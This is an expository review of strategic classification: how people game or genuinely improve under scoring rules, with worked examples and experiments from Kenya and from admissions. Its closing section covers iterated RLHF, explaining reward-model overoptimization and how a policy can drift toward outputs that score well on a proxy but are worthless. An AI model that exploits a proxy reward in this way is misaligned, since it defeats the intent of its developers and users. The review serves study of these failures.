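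A classifier can encourage improvement without using any causal feature, so correlative features need not always be left out. Suppose study raises learning one for one, and the school looks only at a test score, which is an effect of learning. Raising study by a and the score by b takes a pupil ⅝a² − ¾ab + ⅝b² units of effort. The middle term means that raising both together takes less effort. If each point brings one unit of benefit, the pupil does best by raising the score by 1.25 and study by 0.75, so learning rises by 0.75. If the middle term had the opposite sign, the pupil would reduce study by 0.75 in response to the same test. The effect of a classifier therefore depends on the effort that changes require as well as on what causes what.

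### From good incentives to causal inference

Suppose somebody had a general method for designing good incentives. Given the joint distribution of features and outcome, and the cost of changing each feature, it returns a classifier that produces improvement or reports that none exists. Miller, Milli and Hardt prove that such a method could also find the direction of cause and effect in a network of variables, provided one already knows which pairs are directly linked. For a link between A and B, the argument is:

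1. Treat B as the outcome. Make changes to A free, and make any other change cost more than a good decision is worth.
2. If A causes B, some change to A raises the average of B, and a classifier can reward people for making that change. The method must return a classifier.
3. If B causes A, changing A has no effect on B. The method must report that no classifier works.
4. Repeat this for every link.

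Observational records alone do not generally reveal these causal directions, so a method for designing good incentives in every case also needs experiments or causal assumptions.

Step 2 assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. This holds in many standard models, where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, but it fails if A affects only the spread of B. The proof also assumes there are no hidden common causes, so in the school example home support would have to be one of the recorded variables.

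Miller, Milli and Hardt stress that this is not a hardness result, since a designer can still do causal inference. One success also shows less than the theorem may suggest, because the proof requires a method that works for any costs, including the artificial ones in step 1. A school that finds by chance a rule that increases learning discovers only that something its pupils changed affects learning.

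*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who does not know at first which features affect the outcome and uses people's strategic responses as an experiment to find out. If a new admissions rule rewards having books at home, and families buy more books but their children learn no more than before, the school has evidence that books were only correlated with learning.

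### When a scoring rule can induce study

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, start from people's actions rather than their features. A person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, with diminishing or constant returns, and the evaluator sees only the features.

In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying raises each mark more slowly, but the teacher can still make it the best choice because it raises both at once. Matching an hour of study would take ⅔ of an hour of cheating and ⅔ of an hour of copying, or 1⅓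 hours in all. If marks are proportional to effort, studying is at least as good as the alternatives when the test counts for between ⅓ and ⅔ of the grade.

If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, a student could gain the same points with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. The student could use the remaining 20 minutes to raise the marks further, so no weights on the marks could make study worthwhile.

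The general test likewise finds the least total effort, across all actions, needed to raise every feature at least as much as one unit of the desired action does. If this is less than one unit, the evaluator cannot induce the action with any rule that rewards higher features. If it is exactly one unit, a weighted sum of the features is enough. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend the result to mixtures of actions and give an efficient algorithm for finding the weights. But the evaluator must know how much each action raises each feature and which actions are worth encouraging, and Miller, Milli and Hardt point out that this is already causal knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who want to pass a classifier but may not fully understand it or the causal graph.

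### Accuracy before and after people respond

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask when a classifier that uses only causal features is the most accurate once people have responded to it. A small example illustrates their main result. Pupils' study hours are spread evenly from 0 to 10. At every level of study, 60% of pupils have support at home. Supported pupils succeed if they study for at least 3 hours, and the rest succeed if they study for at least 5. The school cannot see who has support, but supported pupils have many books and the others have few. Each extra hour of study lowers a pupil's payoff by 1, getting enough books to look supported lowers it by ½, and a place at the school raises it by 2.

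| Rule for admission | Wrong on past data | Wrong after pupils respond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 8% | 16% |
| 3 hours with many books, otherwise 5 | 0% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 12% | 0% |

The rule that counts books fits past data perfectly. Once the school announces it, unsupported pupils who began with between 1.5 and 4.5 hours buy books, get in and fail. The 5-hour rule does worst on past data because it rejects supported pupils who would have succeeded with 3 or 4 hours. After the announcement, everyone who began above 3 hours studies for 5 and succeeds, while those who began below 3 don't change their hours and would fail if admitted. The 3-hour rule also uses only a causal feature but does worst after pupils respond, so the threshold matters too.

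Góis and colleagues prove that a causal classifier can classify everyone correctly after they respond, if three conditions hold. First, the causal features and a hidden factor together determine the outcome, and raising a feature never makes the outcome worse. Second, the hidden factor affects the outcome only within a bounded region of feature values. Third, people are willing to make the effort needed to leave that region. The classifier stays perfect if people later become willing to make more effort. In the example, though, the 5-hour rule would wrongly reject 6% of pupils if a place were worth only 1.

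The most accurate rule may not produce the most improvement. After pupils respond, 74% study enough to succeed under the 3-hour rule and 70% under the 5-hour rule, because the higher threshold discourages supported pupils who began with 1 to 3 hours.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people who acquire new features have the same chance of success as people who always had them, instead of sorting features into causal and correlative. This is plausible for skills and training, but it would also mean that buying books helps a pupil as much as growing up in a home full of them. Under this assumption, the best threshold for a single feature lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. If the designer cannot estimate the chances of success, the second of these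 is safer because its error is never higher than the first's.

On American survey data about income, their method had an error of 6.4%, compared with 19.5% for Levanon and Rosenfeld's method and 40.6% for a standard classifier. It had the lowest error on four of five data sets. But they simulated the outcomes after people responded, using the same assumption the method relies on, so the tests cannot show whether real people would have improved.

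Improvement also changes which problems are learnable. In the ordinary setting, learning is possible exactly when the set of possible classifiers has a finite VC dimension. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient when people can improve. If everyone can reach a single point where success is certain, a designer who accepts only that point makes no mistakes, however rich the set of classifiers is. Conversely, a set may contain a perfect classifier for people as they are, yet every classifier in it may have an error of at least ½ once people can improve.

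### When gaming is cheaper than improving

If gaming and improvement raise a feature equally and gaming takes less effort, anyone who faces a single test will game it. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies a ladder of tests with rising standards and rewards. At each level, the classifier promotes a person, demotes them, or makes no decision when its confidence is low. The effect of gaming lasts for only one test, while improvement carries over to the next, although skills fade.

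To see why this helps, suppose a person must show 5 units of skill in every round. Gaming takes 1 unit of effort per unit of skill, improvement takes 1.5, and 80% of the skill gained through improvement lasts into the next round. Gaming therefore takes 5 units of effort every round. Improvement takes 7.5 in the first round but only 1.5 in each later one, to replace the 1 unit of skill that was lost. After two rounds, improvement has taken less effort in total than gaming (9 units versus 10).

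Huang and colleagues compare people who never game with people who never improve, assuming that both choose the best immediate effort of the kind they allow themselves. They show that if thresholds rise in small enough steps, people who only improve can do better in the long run than people who only game. Under other sequences of thresholds, gaming does better, and completely unqualified people can reach very high levels. The case for improving depends on people looking ahead, because someone who considers only the next test still prefers to game.

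### Who pays for a higher threshold

In the original game, some qualified people have to pay to reach a higher threshold. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a classifier as the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted. In the earlier example with a single score, people with scores of 5 or more are qualified and each extra unit costs 1:

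| Threshold | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.4 |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 removes as many mistakes as raising it from 5 to 6, but adds three times as much burden. Milli and colleagues prove that any gain in accuracy over the naive threshold increases the burden, provided that looking more likely to be qualified takes more effort and looking less likely takes none. They argue that institutions should consider the thresholds in between instead of automatically choosing the most accurate one.

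The burden can also fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed cost for each point by which a borrower raises their score, so in their model the difference in burden between the two groups grows as the lender raises its threshold.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies groups with unequal costs, as when only some applicants can afford test preparation. Suppose that, in the single-score example, raising the score by one unit costs 1 for group A and 2 for group B, and the designer must use one threshold for both. A threshold of 7 is right for A but rejects B's qualified members between 5 and 6. A threshold of 6 is right for B but admits A's unqualified members between 4 and 5. Every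 threshold in between makes some of both mistakes. If the groups are the same size, all these thresholds are equally accurate. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an optimal classifier's mistakes always favour A and harm B.

Subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave members of both groups worse off. Suppose the designer uses a threshold of 6 and then pays half of B's costs. Both groups can now move 2 units, so the designer raises the threshold to 7 and makes almost no mistakes. But B's qualified members between 5 and 7 now pay more than before, even with the subsidy, and A's members either pay more or lose their places. Hu and colleagues show that such cases, in which only the designer gains, can arise in equilibrium.

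An institution can reply that the burden makes its decisions more accurate, and that people also suffer when they receive loans they cannot repay or places on courses they fail. Milli and colleagues grant that the burden may be acceptable if the classifier leads unqualified people to improve. Góis and colleagues find that people lose in the short term when an institution anticipates their responses, but can gain overall if a mistaken acceptance harms them enough later. In the school example, where a place is worth 2, moving from the 3-hour rule to the 5-hour rule benefits pupils on average if the harm from failing after admission is greater than 2.5. Unsupported pupils gain because they avoid failure. Supported pupils who would have succeeded under the old rule are worse off, because they have to study more or they lose their places.

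### The best fit to past data

Outcomes are usually partly random, and hidden factors such as home support may matter at every level of study, so no classifier can avoid all mistakes. Góis and colleagues show that using only causal features still limits the loss. Such a model cannot use what books reveal about home support, but the relation it has learned still holds after people respond, so its expected logarithmic loss stays bounded. A model that also uses books has no such bound, because if it assigns a probability near 1 to the success of pupils with many books, its loss becomes very large when other pupils buy books and fail.

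An institution can safely use some features that do not cause the outcome, such as effects of the outcome that people cannot alter. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) prove in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that, for two common kinds of goal people may have, a suitable set including such features predicts at least as well as the causes alone. The institution has to know which features people can change. In the paper's example, a car insurer's data link claims to both safety features and the colour of the car, and drivers can lower their premium by choosing another colour without becoming any safer. Even a causal feature can mislead if the change is temporary. The paper cites evidence that drivers changed their behaviour while an insurer monitored them, which made its predictions worse.

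Comparing models on past data does not reveal these problems. The school's rule of counting books was right about every past pupil, and more records of the same kind would have confirmed it, because none of those pupils had bought books to get in. As in the Lucas critique, the rule's accuracy depended on behaviour that the rule gave people a reason to change.

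## How closely real people follow the response models

In the school example, pupils buy books or study whenever they would gain overall, and they do exactly as much of either as they need. Nobody has observed pupils doing this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that research on strategic classification mostly assumes people respond rationally. The experiments on loans, spam and income all simulated the response. Only a few studies have measured what people do when a classifier gives them a reason to change.

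### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report what they believe is the first field test of a decision rule that accounts for gaming in advance. They imitated digital credit apps, which decide whether to lend based on how applicants use their phones. People already game such apps. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

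The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid cash. In some weeks of the first phase, participants had no incentive. In others, they earned money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In the second phase, the app predicted a personal characteristic from several behaviours and paid participants based on the prediction. One offer was up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner".

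To predict responses, the researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ actions a week costs a person cΔ²/2 cents. Someone who earns β cents per action then does best by adding β/c actions. They estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. Paying one cent per action should therefore lead to about 29 more texts a week, but only about two more outgoing calls and one more incoming call.

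People responded roughly in proportion to the payments, as this cost function implies, but they responded less to deductions than to bonuses, which it does not imply. They also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile of this ability finding it twice as easy as those at the 10th. Adjusting a rule's constant term could have undone the uniform shift in the bank simulation, but it cannot undo shifts that vary between people in ways the rule does not observe. In Kenya, the behaviours that were easiest to change also varied most between people once the app paid for them.

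The researchers then compared a standard rule, fitted to data from weeks without incentives, with a robust rule that allowed for the measured costs. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer texts. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents and gave no weight to incoming texts. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the weekly payment, across all the characteristics the app predicted.

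| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Expected if people know the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% lower than the standard version's. The response model was therefore good enough for picking the better rule, but it overestimated how much gaming would raise the standard rule's error, predicting $4.12 when the actual rise was about $0.98.

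Neither rule was accurate in absolute terms. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For the income rule alone, the robust version's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that staff discussed with each participant how to change different kinds of behaviour. The researchers wanted to imitate what people would eventually work out for themselves, so the experiment may overstate how well people respond when a rule is new.

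### Responding to a rule one cannot see

The standard model assumes that people know the classifier. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives several reasons why they usually don't: credit-scoring companies such as FICO keep their models secret, some models are too complex for anyone to interpret fully, and privacy rules may limit what an institution reveals.

In Kenya the researchers chose at random who saw the rule the app used to judge participants. Among participants paid to look like high earners, those who could not see the rule made 4.7 fewer calls a week and sent 12.5 more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who saw it made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant, so the pattern across all the rules is better evidence. Across all of them, 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when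 the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was visible.

People may respond to a hidden rule based on their own guess about how it works. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, cite a finding by Goergen and others that job candidates present themselves as more analytical when they believe an algorithm is assessing them. Björkegren and colleagues recount that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia led households to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently because they guessed that it would count against them.

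Theorists disagree about whether an institution gains from such guesswork. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines the price of opacity as a robust classifier's error when people must estimate the classifier, minus its error when they know it. The price can be positive because even an estimate that is right about nearly everyone may lead many people to change their features in the wrong way. In Kenya the price was negative, because the robust rule's error was $3.71 when hidden and $4.13 when shown. But participants faced each hidden rule only briefly, and none faced a hidden rule for a characteristic after seeing a rule for it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a rule that people have years to work out or that somebody leaks.

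Publishing a robust rule still raised the error much less than publishing a standard one. The increases were 9% and 23%, both relative to the error when the standard rule was kept hidden.

People can also respond to a ranking without trying to win anything. *An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how far a search engine can steer its users. Its browser extension randomly rearranged search results and recorded tens of thousands of clicks, which made it possible to estimate how much a result's position affects its traffic. The experiment measures performative power directly, without assuming anything about users' goals or costs. A model of best response would add little here, since someone who clicks the top result isn't changing their features to get a favorable decision.

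### Dividing effort between features

Even people who know the rule may respond badly to it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) gave 100 Americans an accurate bar chart of the weights in a college admissions model. Participants had to advise a family member on how to divide ten hours among parts of an application, such as the resume and the cover letter. The first four hours spent on any part raised its score by 5 points per hour, the next four by 2.5, and any further hours by 1.

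| Parts of the application | Participants | Found the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, participants spent too little time on the most important part, falling short by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-part version, any time spent on the LinkedIn profile was wasted, but 18 of the 24 participants spent some on it.

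Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this with a rule from behavioural economics, in which people treat a large weight as smaller than it is and a small one as larger. For two features, a person perceives the larger weight θ as

p(θ) = exp(−(−ln θ)^γ),

and gives the other feature what remains. The bias is stronger the further γ is below 1. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. After four hours on the first feature, another hour there adds 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 points to the total, while an hour on the second adds 5 × 0.2 = 1. The best division is eight hours and two. With γ = ½, a person perceives the weights as 0.62 and 0.38, thinks the next hour is worth 1.6 points on the first feature and 1.9 on the second, and ends up spending six hours and four. That is two hours too few on the first feature, close to the average error in the study.

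The study does not show that misperceived weights caused the errors. Participants may have liked to spend some time on everything, a possibility that Ebrahimi and colleagues raise. Misperceived weights also cannot explain why some participants who faced similar weights spent too long on the resume, which started with a lower score. The task was also hypothetical and took about five minutes, whereas real applicants have more at stake and can ask for advice.

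When people misjudge a classifier's weights, some stop short of the threshold and others go further than they need to. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the institution benefits from these mistakes if most of those who fall short are unqualified, but loses if most are qualified. The institution can be worse off than it would be with fully rational applicants, even when it knows about the bias and adjusts its classifier.

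### Noisy response

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, also object to exact best response on theoretical grounds. They point out that real data often lack the discontinuities that exact best response predicts. In the earlier example with a single score, a threshold of 7 left a spike of people at exactly 7 and nobody between 5 and 7.

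Classifiers that are stable when everyone responds exactly can also stop being stable when some people do not respond. When everyone responded, retraining in half-point steps from a threshold of 5 stopped at 6, and a threshold of 7 was stable too. Now suppose 10% of people never change their scores. At a threshold of 7, the only people with scores between 5 and 7 are qualified people who did not respond, so a refit lowers the threshold to 5. Unqualified people then gather at 5, and refitting raises the threshold to 5.5 and then to 6. At 6, lowering the threshold to 5 would correctly admit the qualified people who did not respond, so the next refit returns to 5. The cycle then repeats, and no threshold is stable. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt prove that this problem arises more generally when any positive share of people is not perfectly strategic.

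Their alternative is noisy response, in which each person sees the classifier with some random error and responds as if that perception were correct. People then aim at slightly different thresholds, which spreads out the spike. The paper shows that stable classifiers are more robust under this model and that the best classifier imposes a lower social burden.

The single-score example shows why the burden falls. Suppose people misjudge the threshold by up to one point in either direction, with every error equally likely. A threshold of 7, which made almost no mistakes when people responded exactly, now misclassifies 12.5% of people because it rejects qualified people who aimed too low. Any threshold from 5 to 6 misclassifies only 7.5%. The designer can therefore choose 5, which no qualified person has to raise their score to reach.

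Noise of this kind fits the Kenyan data better than exact response, since people there responded in roughly the right direction but varied a great deal. It fits the admissions study less well. Those participants mostly erred in the same direction, by neglecting the most important feature, so their errors would not average out over a large population.

### Adding decision biases

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build systematic errors into the response with prospect theory, a well-known account of how people choose under risk. In their model, a person with features x chooses the x′ that maximizes

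U(x, x′) = w(p)(1 − r)^α − κw(1 − p)r^β − κλc(x, x′)^β.

Here p is the person's estimated chance of acceptance with features x′. The function w distorts this chance. With the default settings, people treat a 5% chance like 11% and an 80% chance like 68%. The reference point r is the person's rough idea of where they stand, in steps such as 0.2. Acceptance feels like a gain of 1 − r and rejection like a loss of r. The exponents α = 0.8 and β = 0.7 make people less sensitive to differences between large amounts. Losses and effort count κ = 2.25 times as much as gains, and λ sets the importance of effort.

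Suppose a change takes 0.3 units of effort and would raise someone's chance of acceptance from 50% to 90%. A rational person who values acceptance at 1 unit would make the change, since the expected gain of 0.4 is more than the effort of 0.3. With r = 0.6 and λ = 1, the person in this model would not make it, because the improvement feels worth 0.61 and the effort feels like 0.97. With other values, the same biases can lead people to do more than a rational person would.

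Lv and colleagues tested classifiers on six data sets. A classifier trained for rational people lost 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on biased ones. A second classifier, trained with the formula above, was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first on the biased population. On the Adult income data, it scored 81.5% and the first scored 72.4%. When people were rational, the second classifier was about 3 points less accurate than the first on the Adult data and differed from it by roughly a point on the other data sets.

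However, the biased people in these tests were simulated using the same psychological mechanisms. The results show that a designer benefits from knowing the biases, but not that applicants have them. Lv and colleagues took their parameter ranges partly from general behavioural economics research, though they also give a method for estimating the parameters from people's features before and after a change. The Kenyan experiment offers little support for applying loss aversion to payments. Loss-averse people should respond more strongly to deductions than to bonuses, but these participants responded less strongly to deductions, perhaps partly because nobody can make fewer than zero calls.

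### What a wrong response model does to the classifier

Lv and colleagues distinguish two ways a designer can misjudge how people respond. Over-defence means guarding against changes that people do not make, which rejects qualified people, and under-defence means guarding too little, which admits unqualified ones.

In the single-score example, suppose people are willing to raise their score by up to m points, but the designer believes the limit is n. The designer sets the threshold at 5 + n, and the share of wrong decisions is |n − m|/10. A designer who ignores gaming sets the threshold at 5 and gets m/10 of decisions wrong. Anticipating gaming therefore reduces mistakes only if n is less than 2m. Overestimating and underestimating by the same amount cause equally many mistakes, but overestimating also makes the qualified people who get in raise their scores further.

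The Kenyan researchers overestimated the damage from gaming by a factor of about four, but their robust rule still did better than the standard one. One reason is that its expected error if nobody responded was only 2% higher than the standard rule's. It mostly moved weight away from behaviours that were easy to change, rather than making the standard stricter for everyone. A designer who is unsure how people will respond may benefit from adjustments like this, which lose little accuracy if the response model is wrong.

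Simulations in the 2020 version of the study also suggest that rough cost estimates can be enough to greatly reduce error when gaming is severe. In an example chosen to show how badly standard methods can fail, ordinary regression had a squared error of about 3,961 once people responded. The robust method reduced the error to 1.9 with the true costs, and to 10.8 with estimates that doubled those costs and ignored interactions between behaviours.

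Paying people to game a system for weeks is expensive, so a cheaper way to estimate costs would be useful. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by these predictions were generally too low, but their correlation with the measured costs was 0.75.

Hypothetical survey questions did worse, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The answers implied a cost coefficient of 3.8 for sending a text and 5.4 for making a call, while the experiment had estimated 0.035 and 0.48. The survey therefore made texting look about a hundred times harder to change than it was, and missed most of the difference between texts and calls. The researchers used their experimental model to predict how a rule based on the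 survey would perform if people knew the rule. For income, its expected error was $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule based on measured costs, so the survey captured about four fifths of the possible improvement. For intelligence it captured none, although even the measured costs improved that rule by only about a cent.

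## Reward models retrained on the deployed policy's outputs

A reward model's data can change even if people's preferences stay the same, because the policy trained on the reward model determines which outputs people compare. This is the simplest case of performative prediction for reward models. It differs from the Kenya case, where the data changed because people changed what they did.

### From one reward model to the next

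Let s(x, y) be the score that people implicitly give response y to prompt x. If these scores are fixed and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, a round of training has four steps:

1. Developers train a policy to score highly under the current reward model r, with a penalty τ on its KL divergence from a reference policy. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. The policy that does best gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ), where π_ref is the reference policy.
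2. The policy writes two responses to each prompt.
3. People compare them and prefer a to b with probability σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b)).
4. Developers fit a new reward model to these choices.

The first three steps form the distribution map, since they turn a reward model into a distribution of comparisons. The fourth is retraining. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) points out that the usual definitions then carry over. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy on it, collecting comparisons of that policy's outputs and refitting returns the same reward model. It is performatively optimal if no other reward model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on comparisons of outputs from the policy trained on it.

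Developers vary the loop in two important ways. They can fit each reward model to the latest comparisons only, or to every comparison so far, as in the procedure that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. They can also replace the reference policy with the latest policy each round, or keep the original one throughout, as in the version that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses.

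### When a change of outputs changes the fit

With unlimited data, the choice of outputs may make no difference. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers models that are fitted by squared loss and can make any prediction for any case. The best prediction for a case then depends only on the outcomes of cases like it. If deployment makes a case more or less common, its weight in the total loss changes, but its best prediction stays the same as long as the case still occurs.

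The same reasoning applies to comparisons. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the reward model can represent any scores, and every policy has some chance of producing every response. Then the true scores s fit every policy's comparisons best. A single refit finds them, up to a constant for each prompt, and every later refit finds them again, however strongly the policy reacts to the reward model.

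The result fails if the reward model is too simple. Suppose people's preferences stay fixed and the true score of an answer of L words is −((L − 300)/100)², so people like 300 words best. The reward model, however, can only add or subtract a fixed amount per 100 words. If the first policy writes answers of 100 and 200 words, people prefer the longer one 95% of the time, and the reward model adds 3 points per 100 words. A policy trained on it writes longer answers, say 500 and 600 words. People prefer the shorter of these 99% of the time, so the refitted model subtracts 5 points per 100 words, and the next policy goes back to writing short answers.

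Fitting the reward model to both rounds together gives a slope of −0.08 points per 100 words, which hardly pushes the policy toward longer or shorter responses. Pooling the rounds therefore stops the swings in length, but only a reward model that can represent a curve would identify 300 words as the best length.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem without collecting new comparisons. It shows that a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate of the one needed for the updated policy, so more data of the same kind will not correct it. The paper's method refits the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to outputs that the updated policy is more likely to produce. Doing this after every few policy updates clearly improved results on summarization and chatbot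 tasks. But reweighting cannot help with outputs missing from the old data, such as the 500-word answers in the example above.

When data are limited, a flexible reward model has a related problem, because people never judge responses that the policy almost never writes. The procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by fitting the reward model with a bonus for scores under which some policy could earn a very high reward. Untested responses then get optimistic scores, so the policy tries them and people can judge them.

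### Accurate predictions about worthless outputs

A stable reward model can capture people's preferences exactly, but a performatively optimal one often will not, because prediction loss is lowest when people's choices are easy to predict, whether or not they like the outputs they see.

Suppose people compare each of the policy's outputs with a text written by a human expert. The policy can write useful answers, which people prefer to the expert's text 60% of the time, or gibberish, which they prefer 1% of the time. An accurate reward model scores useful answers 0.4 above the expert's text and gibberish 4.6 below it. A policy trained on this model writes useful answers, and the reward model's expected logarithmic loss is then 0.673, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by always predicting even odds.

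Suppose another reward model scores gibberish correctly but places useful answers 15 points below the expert's text. The policy trained on it writes gibberish, people reject nearly all of it, and the loss falls to 0.056. The reward model is badly wrong about useful answers, but the policy hardly ever writes them, so the error adds little to the loss. In the terms used for the bank, the loss fell through steering. A developer who compared the two reward models by how well each predicted people's choices after deployment would pick the one that leads the policy to write gibberish.

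Retraining with unlimited data would correct this model. If τ = 1 and the reference policy writes both kinds of output equally often, about one output in 33,000 would still be useful, and enough comparisons would reveal the true score of useful outputs. With a few thousand comparisons, however, the developers would probably see no useful outputs, and so would have no evidence for changing their score.

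Accuracy is an incomplete goal even when no steering is involved. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than less accurate ones if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. Accuracy here means ranking pairs correctly. It does not measure the gaps between scores, and small gaps give the policy little to learn from. Under long training with the less accurate models, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

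### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Gao (2023), in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons, a proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the proxy. Past some point, further training against the proxy lowers the gold score, a decline known as overoptimization.

Wolf and colleagues used this method to test whether retraining the proxy solves the problem. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, their main proxy had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled one of each pair as preferred. The researchers then trained a new proxy, trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps, and scored the policy on 2,000 new instructions. They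 repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. The gold model never changed, so preferences stayed fixed across rounds.

They varied three parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the proxy | Latest round, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling best, sampling slightly better than latest |
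| Proxy that the policy trains on | Latest, mean score or lowest score of all proxies so far, or a proxy with averaged weights | Combining proxies no better than using the latest |
| Starting point of the policy | Original supervised model, latest policy, or a blend of earlier policies | Original model most reliable, latest policy worst |

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. Responses could run to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so in the longest ones each token had become, on average, roughly twice as likely as at the start. By the fourth round, in which the policy was restarted from the original model, the gold score stayed positive beyond that point however the researchers combined the data. Pooling did best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

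Pooling could help by retaining earlier kinds of output and by providing more data. In the fourth round, the pooled proxy learned from four times as many comparisons as the others. The sampling option kept earlier outputs without the extra data, and it did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Most of the gain from pooling therefore seems to come from the extra data. Wolf and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier evidence that more training data reduces overoptimization.

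*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) offers somewhat stronger evidence for keeping old data. Its reward model learns from first-round comparisons and from pairs that compare a policy's outputs before and after an update. Leaving out either kind of data made the final policy worse. Because a procedure rather than people produced these labels, the finding is about keeping the reward model useful as the policy changes, not about how well it matches anyone's preferences.

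In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had already overoptimized and its outputs had become less varied, so a better proxy could no longer correct it. Blending earlier policies gave steady improvement on average but failed to recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but discards whatever the policy had learned.

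The alternatives to pooling were more competitive when the proxies were larger, at 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, training on the mean or the lowest score of all proxies so far gave results close to those of pooling.

No configuration eliminated overoptimization, and most improved little after the third round. Average scores also hid part of the problem. When the policy moved far from its starting point, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again in every round, most rapidly in the first.

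*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* had suggested that repeated rounds would bring this kind of partial improvement, reducing extremal Goodhart effects but not regressional ones, two of the variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. An extremal effect occurs when a proxy that works on ordinary outputs fails on unusual ones, and new comparisons of the unusual outputs can correct it. A regressional effect occurs with any imperfect proxy, because choosing the output with the highest score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. The results fit this prediction, but Wolf and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

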